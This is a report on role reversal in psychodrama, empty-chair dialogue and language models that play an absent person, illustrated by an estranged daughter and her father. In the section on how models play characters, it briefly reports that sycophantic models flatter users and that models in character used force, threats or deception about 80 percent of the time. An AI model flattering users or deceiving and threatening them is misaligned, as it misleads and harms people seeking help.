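# Role Reversal in Therapy and with AI: Psychodrama, the Empty Chair and Language Models That Play the Other Person

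## What role reversal is and who plays the other person

Role reversal is a psychotherapy technique in which the client speaks and acts as another person, usually someone the client is in conflict with. It comes from psychodrama, a form of group therapy in which clients act out scenes from their lives as well as talking about them. The physician Jacob L. Moreno created psychodrama, and other therapies later adapted role reversal for their own use. Language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next, can now play one of the parts.

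Suppose a woman has not spoken to her father for four years. She knows what she would say to him and has a fair idea of what he would answer, but he won't come to therapy with her, so someone or something has to stand in for him.

In a psychodrama group, the daughter is the protagonist, the person whose situation the group acts out. The therapist, as director, runs the scene and decides when people change places. In an example from Blatner's (2005) textbook chapter on psychodrama, the director says "Pick someone to be dad", and the protagonist looks around the group and picks somebody by intuition. That person is now an auxiliary, the term for anyone who plays someone else in the protagonist's scene. The auxiliary has never met the father, so the daughter may have to play him first while the auxiliary watches and picks up his words and manner. *The Core Techniques of Morenian Psychodrama*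 (Cruz, Sales and colleagues, 2018) includes this among the uses of role reversal. It also notes that the auxiliary can come from the therapy team, so a therapist may voice the father instead of a group member.

She can also play him herself, moving to a second chair when it is his turn to speak. Or she can describe him to a language model and have it answer as him. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), each model used a detailed background story to play a stranger in difficulty while a human participant practised listening.

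The roles can also be swapped, with the daughter typing as her father. The model may then act only as a guide, as in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), where the participant spoke as a refugee and the model led them through departure, travel and arrival. Or the model may play the daughter, which needs no new technology, since *EmoLLM* (2026) already used a model to write the user's side of conversations for research.

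### The two halves

In a full role reversal, the daughter speaks as her father and also hears her own words from his position, because someone else has taken her place. *Re-enacting the Bodily Self on Stage* (2019) describes this as a symmetrical exchange in which the protagonist (here, the daughter) enacts the other person while the auxiliary takes her position and repeats her actions and messages.

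*Role reversal in psychodrama* (Kellermann, 1994) describes a case in which both halves of the reversal matter. Mary begs her mother, played by someone in the room, to look at her, but the mother turns away. The director then has the two switch places. As her mother, Mary says she would hold her daughter if only she knew how to convey her love, and she embraces the person now playing Mary. Still holding on, she returns to her own part and can let herself feel the affection. Nobody consulted the real mother, so the mother's words and the embrace both came from Mary.

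Being played by someone else can also be unpleasant. Kellermann retells a report by Zerka Moreno, who developed psychodrama with her husband, about a mother who swapped places with her daughter Kay after an argument over clothes. Afterwards the mother asked, "Am I really as aggressive as Kay portrayed me?" She had to see Kay play her to ask this, because she could not have learned how Kay would portray her just by playing Kay.

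Many techniques use only one half of role reversal. In the mirror technique, which Cruz and colleagues list as a separate psychodrama method, the protagonist watches an auxiliary reproduce her posture and words but doesn't play anyone else. In empty-chair dialogue, the client speaks to an absent person imagined in a chair, and often speaks as that person, but nobody plays the client.

| Arrangement | Who speaks as the father | Who speaks as the daughter | Does she speak as him? | Does she meet herself? |
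|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father and daughter swap places in person | Daughter | Father | Yes | Yes, as he plays her |
| Psychodrama, after the swap | Daughter | Group member | Yes | Yes, as the group member plays her |
| Mirror technique | Another group member, if needed | Group member, while she watches | No | Yes |
| Empty-chair dialogue | Daughter, from his chair | Daughter, from her own chair | Yes | Only in imagination |
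| Therapist voices him throughout | Therapist | Daughter | No | No |
| Model plays him throughout | Model | Daughter | No | No |
| She plays him and a model guides her | Daughter | Nobody | Yes | No |
| She plays him and a model plays her | Daughter | Model | Yes | Yes, as the model plays her |

When a therapist or a model plays the father throughout, the daughter does no role reversal. She may get useful practice talking to him, but she never has to speak from his side.

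The in-person swap, which Kellermann calls reciprocal role reversal, is the only form in which the father can object that he never said that. When a stand-in represents the absent father, which Kellermann calls the "representational" form, the daughter works on her own inner picture of him. Kellermann regards the aim as coming to terms with that picture more than with the outside world. The client also works on an inner picture in the empty-chair exercise. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) describes the grieving client's partner in a standard version of the exercise as a projection of what the client remembers, fears or hopes the dead person would have said.

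Kellermann considers complete role reversal impossible, even between two willing people in the same room, because no one can fully grasp another person's feelings and motives, let alone reproduce them. He cites the Morenos' view that role reversal works better the closer two people are psychologically, socially and ethnically.

### From Moreno to the chatbot

Accounts differ on when psychodrama began. Cruz and colleagues date it to 1921, when Moreno was still in Vienna, and Blatner dates it to the mid-1930s, after Moreno had moved to the United States. In the late 1940s Fritz Perls, a psychoanalyst who had come to New York from South Africa, attended Moreno's open sessions there. Perls went on to found gestalt therapy and used the chair technique in it. Pugh (2019), in *A brief history of chairwork*, writes that Perls's crucial change was to have clients enact all the roles themselves. This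 meant that a technique that had needed a group could be used in a session with one client and one therapist.

Blatner grants that a client who plays every part exposes her own projections more clearly, but he thinks the empty chair lacks the force of a living person who answers back. He adds that auxiliaries often raise points that would not have occurred to the director.

Chairwork is now the general name for techniques in which clients move between chairs that stand for other people or for parts of the self. Perls, a performer, taught it through demonstrations. Leslie Greenberg, who trained with Perls's wife Laura, admired the effects but found the method "unteachable in any systemic way", as Pugh quotes him. From the 1970s Greenberg studied which steps led to change, and he helped develop emotion-focused therapy, which combines chairwork with a warm, accepting therapist. In psychodrama,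 the Morenos closed a 1955 paper on role reversal with twenty-six hypotheses about how it works. Kellermann wrote almost forty years later that most of them had never been tested empirically.

The digital versions put back the second voice that Perls had removed. In *MIND* (2025), a model voices the distorted thoughts of the user's inner self, and the user comforts that self. This is close to a two-chair dialogue, the kind of chairwork that sets one part of the client against another. Other systems are unrelated to therapy. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025), users play several roles in a simulation one after another, and between roles a model asks them what they learned and what they would do differently.

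### Relief, understanding and how to tell them apart

Catharsis is relief through expressing strong emotion, as when the daughter shouts at the empty chair, cries and goes home feeling lighter. In reflection, the client comes to understand themselves, the other person or the relationship differently, and can put that understanding into words. The daughter might say, for example, that her father falls silent when he is frightened, and that she had always taken the silence for contempt.

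Reflection need not end in forgiveness. She might conclude that he knew what he was doing. *Experiential therapies including Chairwork* (Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás, 2026) describes how unfinished business, the therapists' term for lasting unresolved hurt or resentment toward someone important, can end with the client either understanding the other person or holding that person to account. Reflection doesn't have to be accurate either, and an absent father can't correct it. Zerka Moreno's rule was that protagonists should act out their own truth, however distorted it looks to a spectator.

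Psychodramatists see emotional release and integration as compatible. Blatner reports Moreno's principle that a release of feeling should be followed by a "catharsis of integration", in which clients work out how those feelings can fit into their lives. In his clinical judgment, release is occasionally enough by itself, but more often clients also need to examine the beliefs behind the scene they acted out.

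Such a study has to measure understanding as well as relief, because a distress questionnaire will show improvement whether participants understand the father better or only feel relieved. Researchers could ask each participant to write an account of the quarrel from the father's side before and after treatment, and have raters score the accounts without knowing who received which treatment. The study also needs a comparison group, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. Researchers also need to repeat the same measures weeks or months later to find out whether any new view of the father lasts.

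Researchers usually report the size of a change as an effect size, *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The meaning of *d* depends heavily on which two averages are compared.

In an invented trial, distress is measured on a scale whose standard deviation is 10 points. Forty people do role reversal, and their average falls from 30 to 22, a pre-post change of 8 points, or *d* = 0.8. Forty others sit on a waiting list over the same weeks, and their average falls from 30 to 25. The difference between the groups is therefore only 3 points, or *d* = 0.3, and most of the improvement would probably have come without the treatment. If both groups average 23 three months later, role reversal only brought relief sooner. The distress scale also doesn't measure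 whether anyone thinks differently about their father.

Ottingerová and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials of therapies that include chairwork and found effect sizes from 0.20 to 1.73. Their inclusion rules allowed both controlled and pre-post comparisons, so an effect size from that range is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of comparison it came from.

### How a language model plays a character

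A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, conversations and web pages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the result to an author who must model the psychology of the characters in a story. Making a model play the father therefore takes little more than a description (retired, proud, changes the subject when anyone cries) and an instruction to stay in character. The model then continues the conversation with lines that such a man might say. The daughter supplies the details particular to him, and the model fills in the rest from general patterns in its training text. In *ConflictLens* (2025), a training tool for couples, the absent partner contributes only the text messages in screenshots of a quarrel that the user uploads. The system estimates how both partners behave in conflict, the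 user adjusts the estimates, and the model writes a 15-turn argument between the two.

Developers then train the model again on dialogues, reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies. This produces the default character that Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, and any other role is added on top of it. The added role may be shallow, since Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but barely changed what it internally represented as true. The prompt in *EmoLLM* seems designed to counter a pull back toward helpfulness, with instructions that the model is the user, "NOT the assistant", and must not start solving the problem. The resulting model can also be prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions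 and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that such a model prompted users far less often to consider the other person's perspective.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a character's behaviour comes from the underlying model. They stopped 40 stories partway through, had six recent models continue playing the characters, and at each of 3,846 decisions checked what the same model did without the character description. About three times in four, the model's default action already fell within what the character would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more often the milder one. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. The original author has her accept, but under all six models the story ended without her accepting or refusing. A model playing a daughter's father might likewise neither apologise nor hang up. But when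 a character called for crossing a line by force, threat or deception, the models did so about 80 percent of the time. These were fictional people dealing with one another, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a model would play a real man to his own daughter.

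## Psychodrama: the client and the other person change places

A classical psychodrama session has a warm-up, an action phase in which the group plays out one member's scene, and a sharing phase in which members talk about what the scene stirred up in them. Role reversal happens in the action phase, but it relies on the other two. Most people need preparation before they will speak as their own father in front of a group, and time afterwards to make sense of what they said.

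### From the warm-up to the first scene

The director uses the warm-up to help the group feel safe and loosen up. *Psychodrama* (Orkibi, 2025) lists free conversation, theatre games and exercises on a set topic such as family rules. The group then usually settles on one member as the protagonist. The director interviews her briefly about the problem, she picks her auxiliaries, and together they turn part of the room into the place where the scene happened. From then on she acts as if the scene were happening now and talks to the people in it instead of about them. If she says that her father never listened, the director asks her for one occasion when he didn't and has her tell him so in that scene.

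One common plan starts with the present problem, goes back to recent events and often to childhood, and then returns to the present with what the protagonist has learned. She may finish by rehearsing a future conversation. Orkibi, drawing on Kellermann, lists four jobs for the director: the therapist makes sure the work helps the protagonist, the analyst interprets it, the producer stages it, and the group leader looks after the people watching. The protagonist's treatment takes priority if a dramatic ending would harm her.

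### One role reversal in detail

In an invented session, the protagonist is the daughter who has not spoken to her father for four years. In their last conversation, in his kitchen, she told him she was getting divorced, and he turned on the radio. She picks Paul, a group member, to play her father, and sets out two chairs and a box to represent the radio.

The director first has her play her father to show Paul the role. She sits down heavily, folds her arms and says, "What do you want me to say?" while reaching for the radio. The director lets her continue until Paul can imitate the voice and the gesture, then sends her back to her own place by the door.

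Now Paul says the line and reaches for the radio. She says, "You could have said anything. Why did you turn that on?" Any answer Paul made up would be his own, so the director calls for a role reversal. Kellermann describes a director doing the same with Yvonne, who had asked the auxiliary playing her dead mother to forgive her. The director had Yvonne take her mother's place and decide for herself whether she was ready for forgiveness.

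The daughter sits in her father's chair while Paul stands by the door and repeats her words, "You could have said anything. Why did you turn that on?" As her father, she answers, "I was listening to it." She has been giving this answer on his behalf for four years. Switching them back now would give her nothing new, so the director leaves her in the chair, interviews her as the father, and asks what went through his mind when she told him. After a while she says, "That she'd end up on her own in a kitchen, like me. I didn't know what to say to her."

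The director sends her back so she can hear this as herself. Paul, in the father's chair again, says, "I didn't know what to say to you." She looks at the floor and doesn't reply.

The daughter may be feeling something she can't put into words, so the director tries doubling, in which someone voices what the protagonist leaves unsaid. Another group member, Ines, stands just behind her, copies her posture and says, "I wanted you to ask if I was all right." Cruz and colleagues note that directors can use a double to test their own reading of the protagonist. Because the reading may be wrong, Orkibi considers it crucial to ask the protagonist whether she wants to repeat, correct or reject the line. The daughter corrects it: "No. I wanted you to be angry with my husband."

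If she then starts shouting that sentence over and over, the director can calm the scene with mirroring. Ines takes her place by the door and replays the last few minutes with Paul while the daughter watches from the side. "I've still got my coat on," the daughter says. She had never noticed that she was already halfway out of the door when she gave him the news. Watching gives her some distance, but Cruz and colleagues warn that a protagonist may feel ridiculed by the imitation, and they recommend a professional auxiliary for the part.

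A director may also decide against a role reversal. Kellermann retells a case in which the psychodramatist Karp worked with a sexually abused woman and took care not to have her play any of the abusers. Karp reasoned that many victims get lost in trying to understand and forgive. Kellermann also advises using role reversal sparingly, or not at all, with psychotic patients and others whose sense of self it might confuse.

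### Closing and sharing

Before the action phase ends, the daughter might say one last thing to her father or practise a phone call she may never make. The auxiliaries then de-role (step out of the parts they played), and the group sits down together.

During sharing, group members must speak from their own experience and not analyse, criticise or advise. A man in the group might say that he walked out of the room when his son told him about a divorce, and that he has never explained why. He may not tell the daughter to ring her father. The people who played roles can also give role feedback. Paul might say, "As your father, I was ashamed when you looked at the radio."

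Paul has never met the daughter's father, so Paul's shame is not evidence of what her father felt. But until now almost everything the "father" has said came from her, and Paul and the man with the son can suggest possibilities she had not thought of.

### How role reversal might work

Kellermann divides role reversal into three processes that depend on one another. The first is empathic role-taking, in which the daughter uses her memories of her father, and her own feelings while she sits in his chair, to work out what he may have felt. In the second, she reproduces his behaviour, sitting and talking as he does. Moreno thought that empathy alone could not explain role reversal, because the person in the role is "not only feeling but doing".

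The third process is feedback on oneself. The daughter, sitting in her father's chair, sees a woman in a coat accusing him, and she can notice how that woman comes across and how playing him affects her. Kellermann gives the example of Tom, who kept interrupting the other members of his group. After swapping places with Carin, who found it hard to speak up, he came to sympathise with her position and later became less domineering.

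Moreno had another explanation, for cases where the other person is absent. He thought that people put a great deal of energy into their inner images of parents, partners and enemies, and that they get this energy back by playing those figures themselves. The energy is a metaphor, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it.

The three-process account is easier to test. Lim, Carollo and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased activation in left prefrontal cortex during role-play*, credit it to Holmes and colleagues, who edited the book that contains Kellermann's chapter. Lim's team recruited 41 pairs of friends and recorded activity at the front of the brain with light sensors worn on the head. Each pair had three five-minute conversations about shopping for a gift, one as themselves, one as two people they both knew, and one as each other. Playing an acquaintance requires role-taking and reproduction.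 Playing each other should add feedback, because each person also sees someone else play them.

Activity in one region on the left, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about oneself, was lower when the friends played acquaintances than when they spoke as themselves. Playing each other made no further significant difference, so the experiment found no separate sign of feedback. It was not a strong test, however, because only 44 of the 82 participants had usable data from that region in the main analysis, and 24 had worn pandemic masks that hid much of the face their friend was supposed to read. The participants also scored higher on an empathy questionnaire at the end of the session than before it, but they had all gone through all three conversations and there was no control group, so the rise can't be credited to role reversal.

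The lack of testing that Kellermann noted lasted well into this century. Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal's *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* (2019) concluded that there was no evidence-based explanation of why psychodrama works.

### What the trials measured

Researchers have done more to test whether psychodrama works at all. The best-known figures for individual techniques come from a meta-analysis by Kipper and Ritchie (2003), which statistically pooled 25 experiments published between 1965 and 1999, with 1,325 participants in all. *Psychodrama Group Therapy for Social Issues* (López-González, Morales-Landazábal and Topa, 2021) gives the meta-analysis's overall effect size as 0.95, which is large, and reports that role reversal and doubling were the most effective techniques.

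That result is less secure than it looks. Wang, Ding and Luo (2024), in *Effectiveness of psychodrama on mental health outcomes based on Chinese samples*, object that Kipper and Ritchie included non-randomised studies, left out key details of how they searched for studies and assessed bias, and counted outcomes such as decision-making alongside psychological ones. Kellermann reports a further problem with the research on role reversal. When Carlson-Sabelli reviewed it in 1989, most studies had participants playing fantasy characters, and some of those studies may be among Kipper and Ritchie's 25. Playing an invented character differs from playing your own father because you have no history with the character and can't be wrong about them.

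Later reviews mostly looked at psychodrama as a whole therapy. López-González and colleagues included only studies of group psychodrama that used all three classic phases and had a comparison group. They found 14 randomised trials and one partly randomised trial, with 642 participants in total, about 43 per trial. The trials covered very different problems, and the reviewers concluded that psychodrama improves symptoms across a wide range of them.

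Wang and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials from mainland China with 332 participants. The overall effect was 0.77, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.95. It was 0.71 for reducing illness and 0.89 for promoting health. Those are substantial effects, but the review allowed comparison groups that got no treatment, which in China commonly means health-education lectures. Some of the advantage may therefore come from meeting regularly in a supportive group, whatever the group does there. (A larger meta-analysis found a medium effect but pooled psychodrama with drama therapy.)

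Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal looked most closely at the quality of the research. Their review covers 31 publications from 2007 to 2017, 12 of them from Turkey. Twelve of the studies they reviewed were randomised, and they checked these for six possible sources of bias. None had a low risk of bias on all six, and in nine they could not tell whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly.

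None of the 12 studies had dealt adequately with participants' expectations either. Patients always know they are getting psychodrama, and if they expect it to help, they may report that it did. Researchers can limit this by giving the comparison group an equally credible alternative and checking how much each group expects to improve. No study had done both. All the main outcomes were self-reported, so expectations could affect them directly.

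Nine of the 11 purely quantitative randomised studies measured participants again between ten weeks and a year after treatment, with mixed results. In a 2014 trial by Karataş with 45 university students, psychodrama improved well-being and reduced hopelessness, but ten weeks later only the reduction in hopelessness remained. In Smokowski's trial with 81 Latino adolescents in the United States, psychodrama did no better than a support group at the end of treatment but did better a year later. However, more than a fifth of the participants had dropped out, and the researchers had not corrected for it.

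These trials can show that people feel or function better, but they provide much less evidence about reflection. The main outcomes in the review include aggression, anxiety, burnout and smoking, but not whether the protagonist understands the other person differently. When participants did describe new understanding, their measured outcomes did not always change. Dogan (2010) randomly assigned 21 master's students with interpersonal difficulties to psychodrama or a course on effective learning. The psychodrama students reported insight and greater self-understanding, but the two groups did not differ on a measure of insecure attachment.

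McVea's (2011) study is the closest to the daughter's situation. It involved 17 adults with unresolved painful emotional experiences, whom the researchers followed for three months. After a psychodrama workshop of two and a half days, the participants reported less distress in their relationships, but not fewer symptoms. Everyone in the study attended the workshop, so they might have felt better anyway. The effect of role reversal also can't be separated from that of everything else that happened over those days.

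### Speaking as the person you quarrelled with

Wu, Cameirao and Brown (2025), in *Role reversal enhances an understanding of the other*, tested something close to role reversal on its own. They had 57 university students recount a conflict with another person in three ways: in the first person, in the third person, and in what the researchers call the "fictional first-person", where the student plays the other person and speaks as "I". The students filled in a questionnaire after each telling.

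In the ordinary first person, the daughter would say, "I told him about the divorce, and he turned on the radio." In the fictional first person, she says, "She told me about the divorce, and I turned on the radio." The events are the same, but she is now describing them from his point of view, and she can hardly go on for long without giving him a reason for turning on the radio.

The students reported significantly more insight into the other person's actions from speaking as that person than from telling the story as themselves. They also felt more connected with that person, but did not report more insight into their own behaviour.

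Each student's answers after one telling were compared with their own answers after another, so the result can't come from having more perceptive students in one group. The conflicts were the students' own, which answers Carlson-Sabelli's complaint about fantasy characters. The procedure also involved far less than a psychodrama session, which includes a warm-up, auxiliaries and sharing. If a retelling is enough to make people feel that they understand someone better, that feeling may not require much of what a psychodrama session includes.

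The missing gain in self-insight matters more, because psychodramatists have always promised both kinds of insight. Cruz and colleagues say one purpose of role reversal is to see oneself as the other person does. Kellermann's account suggests why the students may not have gained this. Retelling a quarrel as the other person involves role-taking and some reproduction, but no one plays the student. The daughter noticed her coat because Ines was playing her. If this explanation is right, adding a partner who plays the student should raise self-insight, which an experiment could easily test.

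A simpler possible explanation is that people telling a story from their own side already feel that they understand their own behaviour well, which leaves little room for improvement. The sample of 57 participants may also have been too small to detect a small effect, so the study's failure to show a gain doesn't establish that there was none.

The positive result should also be read with some caution. The students knew which perspective they had just taken, and after spending several minutes explaining a flatmate's motives, they may have felt obliged to say that it helped. They also rated their own insight, which doesn't show that they could put an insight into words. They filled in the questionnaires straight after each telling, so the study is evidence of an immediate change but can't show whether they still saw the flatmate differently a month later.

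### Does it make people more accurate?

A student who reports more insight into a flatmate may understand her better, or may only feel surer of a guess. Telling these apart requires a right answer to compare the guess with, and Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) used tests that had one. In some, participants judged emotions from photographs of eyes, faces or postures, or told fake smiles from real ones. In others, they predicted another person's preferences or views. The researchers also surveyed 336 people about the experiments, and found the belief that it helps to put yourself in the other person's place so widespread that they called it genuine common sense.

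Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports on 25 experiments in which perspective-taking didn't help. If anything, it "decreased accuracy overall while increasing confidence in judgment". Even couples who had been together for a decade on average thought they had got about 13 of 20 answers about their partner right, when they had got about five.

This could explain the results of Wu and colleagues. If imagining someone's point of view makes people more confident but no more accurate, we should expect higher ratings of insight whether or not the students had learned anything true. Wu and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy, which would have also required the other person's account of the quarrel.

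A psychodramatist could fairly reply that these experiments tested something other than role reversal. Reading a stranger's eyes in a photograph has little to do with working out why your father turned on the radio. The participants also had only to think about the other person, whereas a protagonist sits in the other person's chair and adopts their posture and words, which may bring back details that thinking alone does not.

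*Exchanging Social Positions*, an earlier study by Gillespie and Richardson (2011), gives some support to the idea that doing something works better than imagining it. Pairs of people worked on a map task in which one partner gave directions and the other followed them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trading Places*, pairs who swapped positions did much better than pairs who only thought carefully about what the task must be like for their partner.

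But the swap in the map task gave people new information, because those who had been giving directions experienced what it was like to follow them. The daughter learns nothing like that by sitting in Paul's chair, because she still relies on her own picture of her father. In this respect, role reversal with an absent person seems closer to the experiments of Eyal and colleagues than to the map task. Neither set of results suggests that a convincing performance makes the guess behind it correct.

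Moreno wrote that it often matters little whether a protagonist's reconstruction is an identical copy, as long as it captures the dynamics of the situation. That is reasonable if the aim is for the daughter to stop being tormented by a scene in a kitchen, but less reasonable if she plans to ring her father the next day and tell him she knows he was frightened.

Kellermann describes a quarrel in which the other person was in the room and could respond to the guess. Philip had arrived late to a group, and Pamela resented it. The group leader had them swap roles, and for a while they argued just as fiercely from opposite sides. Then Pamela, speaking as Philip, said, "I wish more people would care as much as you do." Philip stopped playing Pamela and apologised, saying he hadn't known she cared so much. Pamela answered that she did, and that this was why his lateness offended her.

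Kellermann presents this as an exception. In his experience, people in a head-on conflict rarely agree to a real exchange of roles while they see each other as enemies. If they do try it, they briefly repeat the opponent's main message and then go back to insisting that they are right. He also cites research by Johnson and Dustin (1970) suggesting that role reversal brings people closer if their positions are already compatible and drives them further apart if they are not.

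## The empty chair: the client plays both sides

Most psychotherapy involves one client and one therapist, so nobody like Paul is there to play the father. With an empty chair, the daughter speaks for both herself and her father. Emotion-focused therapists use a well-studied version of empty-chair dialogue for unfinished business.

*Emotion-Focused Therapy*, a clinical overview by one of the therapy's developers, explains that therapists wait for a "marker" before suggesting the empty chair. A marker is something in the way a client talks that shows which technique might help and whether she is ready for it. For the empty chair, the marker is a lingering, unresolved feeling toward an important person, expressed with strong involvement. A client who mentions in a level voice that her father was distant hasn't shown this marker, but if her voice breaks as she says she has never forgiven him,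 the therapist may bring out a chair.

### One dialogue, turn by turn

Suppose the daughter who stopped speaking to her father goes to an emotion-focused therapist. Her voice shakes when she mentions the radio. The therapist puts an empty chair opposite hers and asks if she would be willing to imagine her father in it and talk to him.

The therapist first helps her picture him by asking where he is looking and what expression he has. "He's looking past me," she says. The therapist asks what happens in her when she sees that, and she says her stomach tightens.

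Then she blames him: "You're selfish. You always were." The therapist asks her to be specific, rather than defending the father or asking whether this is fair. "Tell him what it was like when he turned on the radio." She says, "I stood there in my coat and you put the news on." Then she shrugs and turns to the therapist. "He's old. It doesn't matter now." The therapist notices that she has stopped talking to her father and says, "Tell him it mattered," to direct her back to the chair.

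She starts again, angrily, and begins to cry. Emotion-focused therapists distinguish primary emotions, the first and most direct responses to a situation, from secondary ones, which are responses to other feelings or thoughts, such as anger that covers hurt. The therapist suspects that some of her anger is secondary and asks her to stay with the tears and tell her father what hurts. "I thought I wasn't worth turning round for," she says.

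The therapist asks the client what she needed from him, and she answers, "I needed you on my side." The therapist has her say it again and tells her it was a reasonable thing to want. Clients often see such needs as childish or excessive, and Ottingerová and colleagues describe coming to feel entitled to them as part of the therapy.

The therapist asks her to change chairs. "Be your father. She's just told you she needed you on her side. What do you say?" As her father, the daughter answers, "You'd already made up your mind." The therapist keeps her in the role and asks the father how he feels hearing what she needed. After a silence she says, "I thought it was my fault. She learned from me how to put up with things."

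The therapist sends her back to her own chair and asks what she wants to tell him. She says, "I wish you'd said so. I'd have taken my coat off." She still thinks he let her down, but her view of him has softened.

In another version of the dialogue, she speaks as her father, folds her arms and only repeats that she had made up her mind. The therapist doesn't press her to make him kinder. Back in her own chair, she says, "Then you couldn't do it. That doesn't mean I didn't deserve it." In emotion-focused therapy this also counts as a resolution, because she holds him accountable and no longer takes his silence as a judgment on her.

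### Why it helps that she writes his lines

In both versions, the daughter supplies every word her father says. The therapist's questions influence what she comes up with, but nobody gives her role feedback as Paul did, and nobody adds a possibility from their own life.

Emotion-focused therapists would agree that the daughter is only talking to herself, since the technique is meant to work on her internal view of her father. The overview uses the term "emotion scheme" for a memory stored with the feelings that accompanied it, which a reminder can set off years later. The daughter's scheme might combine the kitchen, the radio and the feeling of not being worth turning round for. The dialogue brings that feeling back while the therapist helps her feel something else alongside it, such as anger on her own behalf or compassion for herself.

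The overview links this to research on memory. When people recall a memory, it may become unstable for a while before the brain stores it again, so a new feeling during that time could become part of it. The outcome trials did not test this hypothesis about why the therapy works.

On this account, the client needs more than catharsis. She has to feel and express the painful emotion, but she also has to make sense of it, and the overview says outright that the old feeling "is not purged". (Later experiments on venting test whether emotional release helps by itself.)

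The father's confession is also harder to dismiss when the client has just said it herself. If the therapist had made it up, the client could dismiss it as a stranger's guess.

In a real case from the overview, a 39-year-old woman who had been depressed for most of her life came to see her father differently without learning any new facts about him. He had survived a concentration camp, and he had hit and criticised her as a child. In her third session, she imagined him in the empty chair and told him that he had destroyed her feelings. The therapist gave short prompts, such as "Tell him how you were afraid of being hit." By the end of the session, she could say that it was normal for a child to need hugs.

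In the tenth session she told her imagined father she understood that he had withdrawn because he had seen terrible things and was perhaps afraid of getting close to anyone he might lose. The camp had been in her case history from the start, but she had taken his coldness as evidence that she was not worth loving. She now attributed it to what had happened to him, but still held him responsible for hurting her. Afterwards she said she was relieved not to have "this anger sitting on my chest anymore".

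The woman's relief came with a new understanding that she could put into words, so it fits the definition of reflection. However, the overview reports no later check on whether the relief lasted, and this is a single case chosen to illustrate the therapy. She always speaks from her own chair in the published passages, so they aren't evidence that speaking as her father changed her view of him.

Some of her sessions used two-chair dialogue, in which one chair is for an inner critic and the other for the part of her that it attacks. Both sides are her own, so there is no other person whose views she might get wrong. In an example from *New Developments in Emotion-Focused Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*, the critic warns that speaking in a meeting will be a disaster because everyone will see how stupid the client is. The client changes chairs and answers, often at first with helplessness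 or despair. The therapist then has the client voice the critic's contempt more sharply, and helps the criticised part say how this hurts and what it needs. The aim is for the critic to soften and for the client to accept both sides. In *Specific effects of Gestalt two-chair dialogue on intrapsychic conflict in counseling* (Greenberg and Dompierre, 1981), clients reported more behaviour change a week after two-chair dialogue than after the comparison treatment. Several chatbots now play the critic or the criticised part.

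### Four effect sizes

*Chairwork in individual psychotherapy* (Pascual-Leone and Baher, 2023) pooled studies of chairwork with individual clients and reported four main effect sizes, each from a different comparison.

| Comparison | Outcome | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| One session of chairwork against empathic responding | Depth of experiencing in the session | 0.90 |
| Before one session of chairwork against after it | Symptoms | 1.73 |
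| One session of chairwork against other methods | Symptom change | 0.02 |
| Treatments that used chairwork several times against treatments without it | Treatment outcome | 0.40 |

Depth of experiencing refers to how closely clients attend to their feelings and use them to understand themselves. Raters usually score it from recordings, using the Experiencing Scale. A client who recounts the quarrel as a series of events gets a low score. She scores higher if she explores what she felt in the kitchen, and higher still if she uses those feelings to reach a new understanding. Maslove's *The differential effects of empathic reflection and the Gestalt empty-chair dialogue* used this scale to compare the two methods with 28 students who had unfinished business.

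The 0.90 therefore means that chairwork took clients considerably deeper than having a therapist listen and reflect back what they said. The top of the scale comes close to what this report calls reflection, but the ratings cover only the session. Pascual-Leone and Baher also found that chairwork may be no better than other interventions at arousing emotion, so its advantage in depth might not come simply from making clients more upset.

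On the distress scale from the earlier invented trial, which has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *d* of 1.73 means that the average client's score falls by about 17 points after a single session. The *d* of 0.02 means that clients who had other methods improved by nearly the same amount, within a fifth of a point. Most of the 17 points must therefore come from things the methods share, such as a therapist's attention, or from improvement that would have happened anyway.

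The difference of 0.40 is the best evidence that chairwork adds something, and it equals 4 points on the same scale. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen client from a treatment with chairwork would do better than one from a treatment without it about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

The benefits of deeper sessions may add up, becoming visible after twelve sessions even if they are too small to see after one. But the treatments may also differ in other ways. A therapist who uses chairs repeatedly probably works with emotion differently for the rest of the hour too, and Pascual-Leone and Baher found signs that the size of the effect depends on the type of therapy. None of the four figures measures whether clients saw the other person differently months later.

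### Trials with people who had unfinished business

The trials closest to the daughter's situation come from Greenberg and his colleagues. In *Resolving "unfinished business"*, Paivio and Greenberg (1995) studied 34 clients with unresolved feelings about someone important. They randomly assigned 17 to experiential therapy with empty-chair dialogue and 17 to a psychoeducational group that taught them about unfinished business.

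The therapy clients improved more on every measure, including general symptoms, distress in relationships, their own main complaints and how far they had resolved the unfinished business. The researchers also asked how clients saw themselves and the other person in that relationship, which very few of the trials discussed so far had done. The therapy group's gains held four months and a year later.

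This is some of the best evidence that empty-chair therapy can produce lasting reflection, but it has weaknesses. The therapy clients had 12 individual sessions of 50 minutes, about ten hours in all, while the comparison group had three two-hour meetings. The extra time or the individual attention from a therapist could account for some of the therapy clients' advantage. The year-long follow-up covered only the therapy group, so it shows that their improvement lasted but not that they would have been worse off by then without the therapy. A questionnaire about the other person can also record that a client now sees her father as less hostile without showing whether she has a new explanation for his behaviour.

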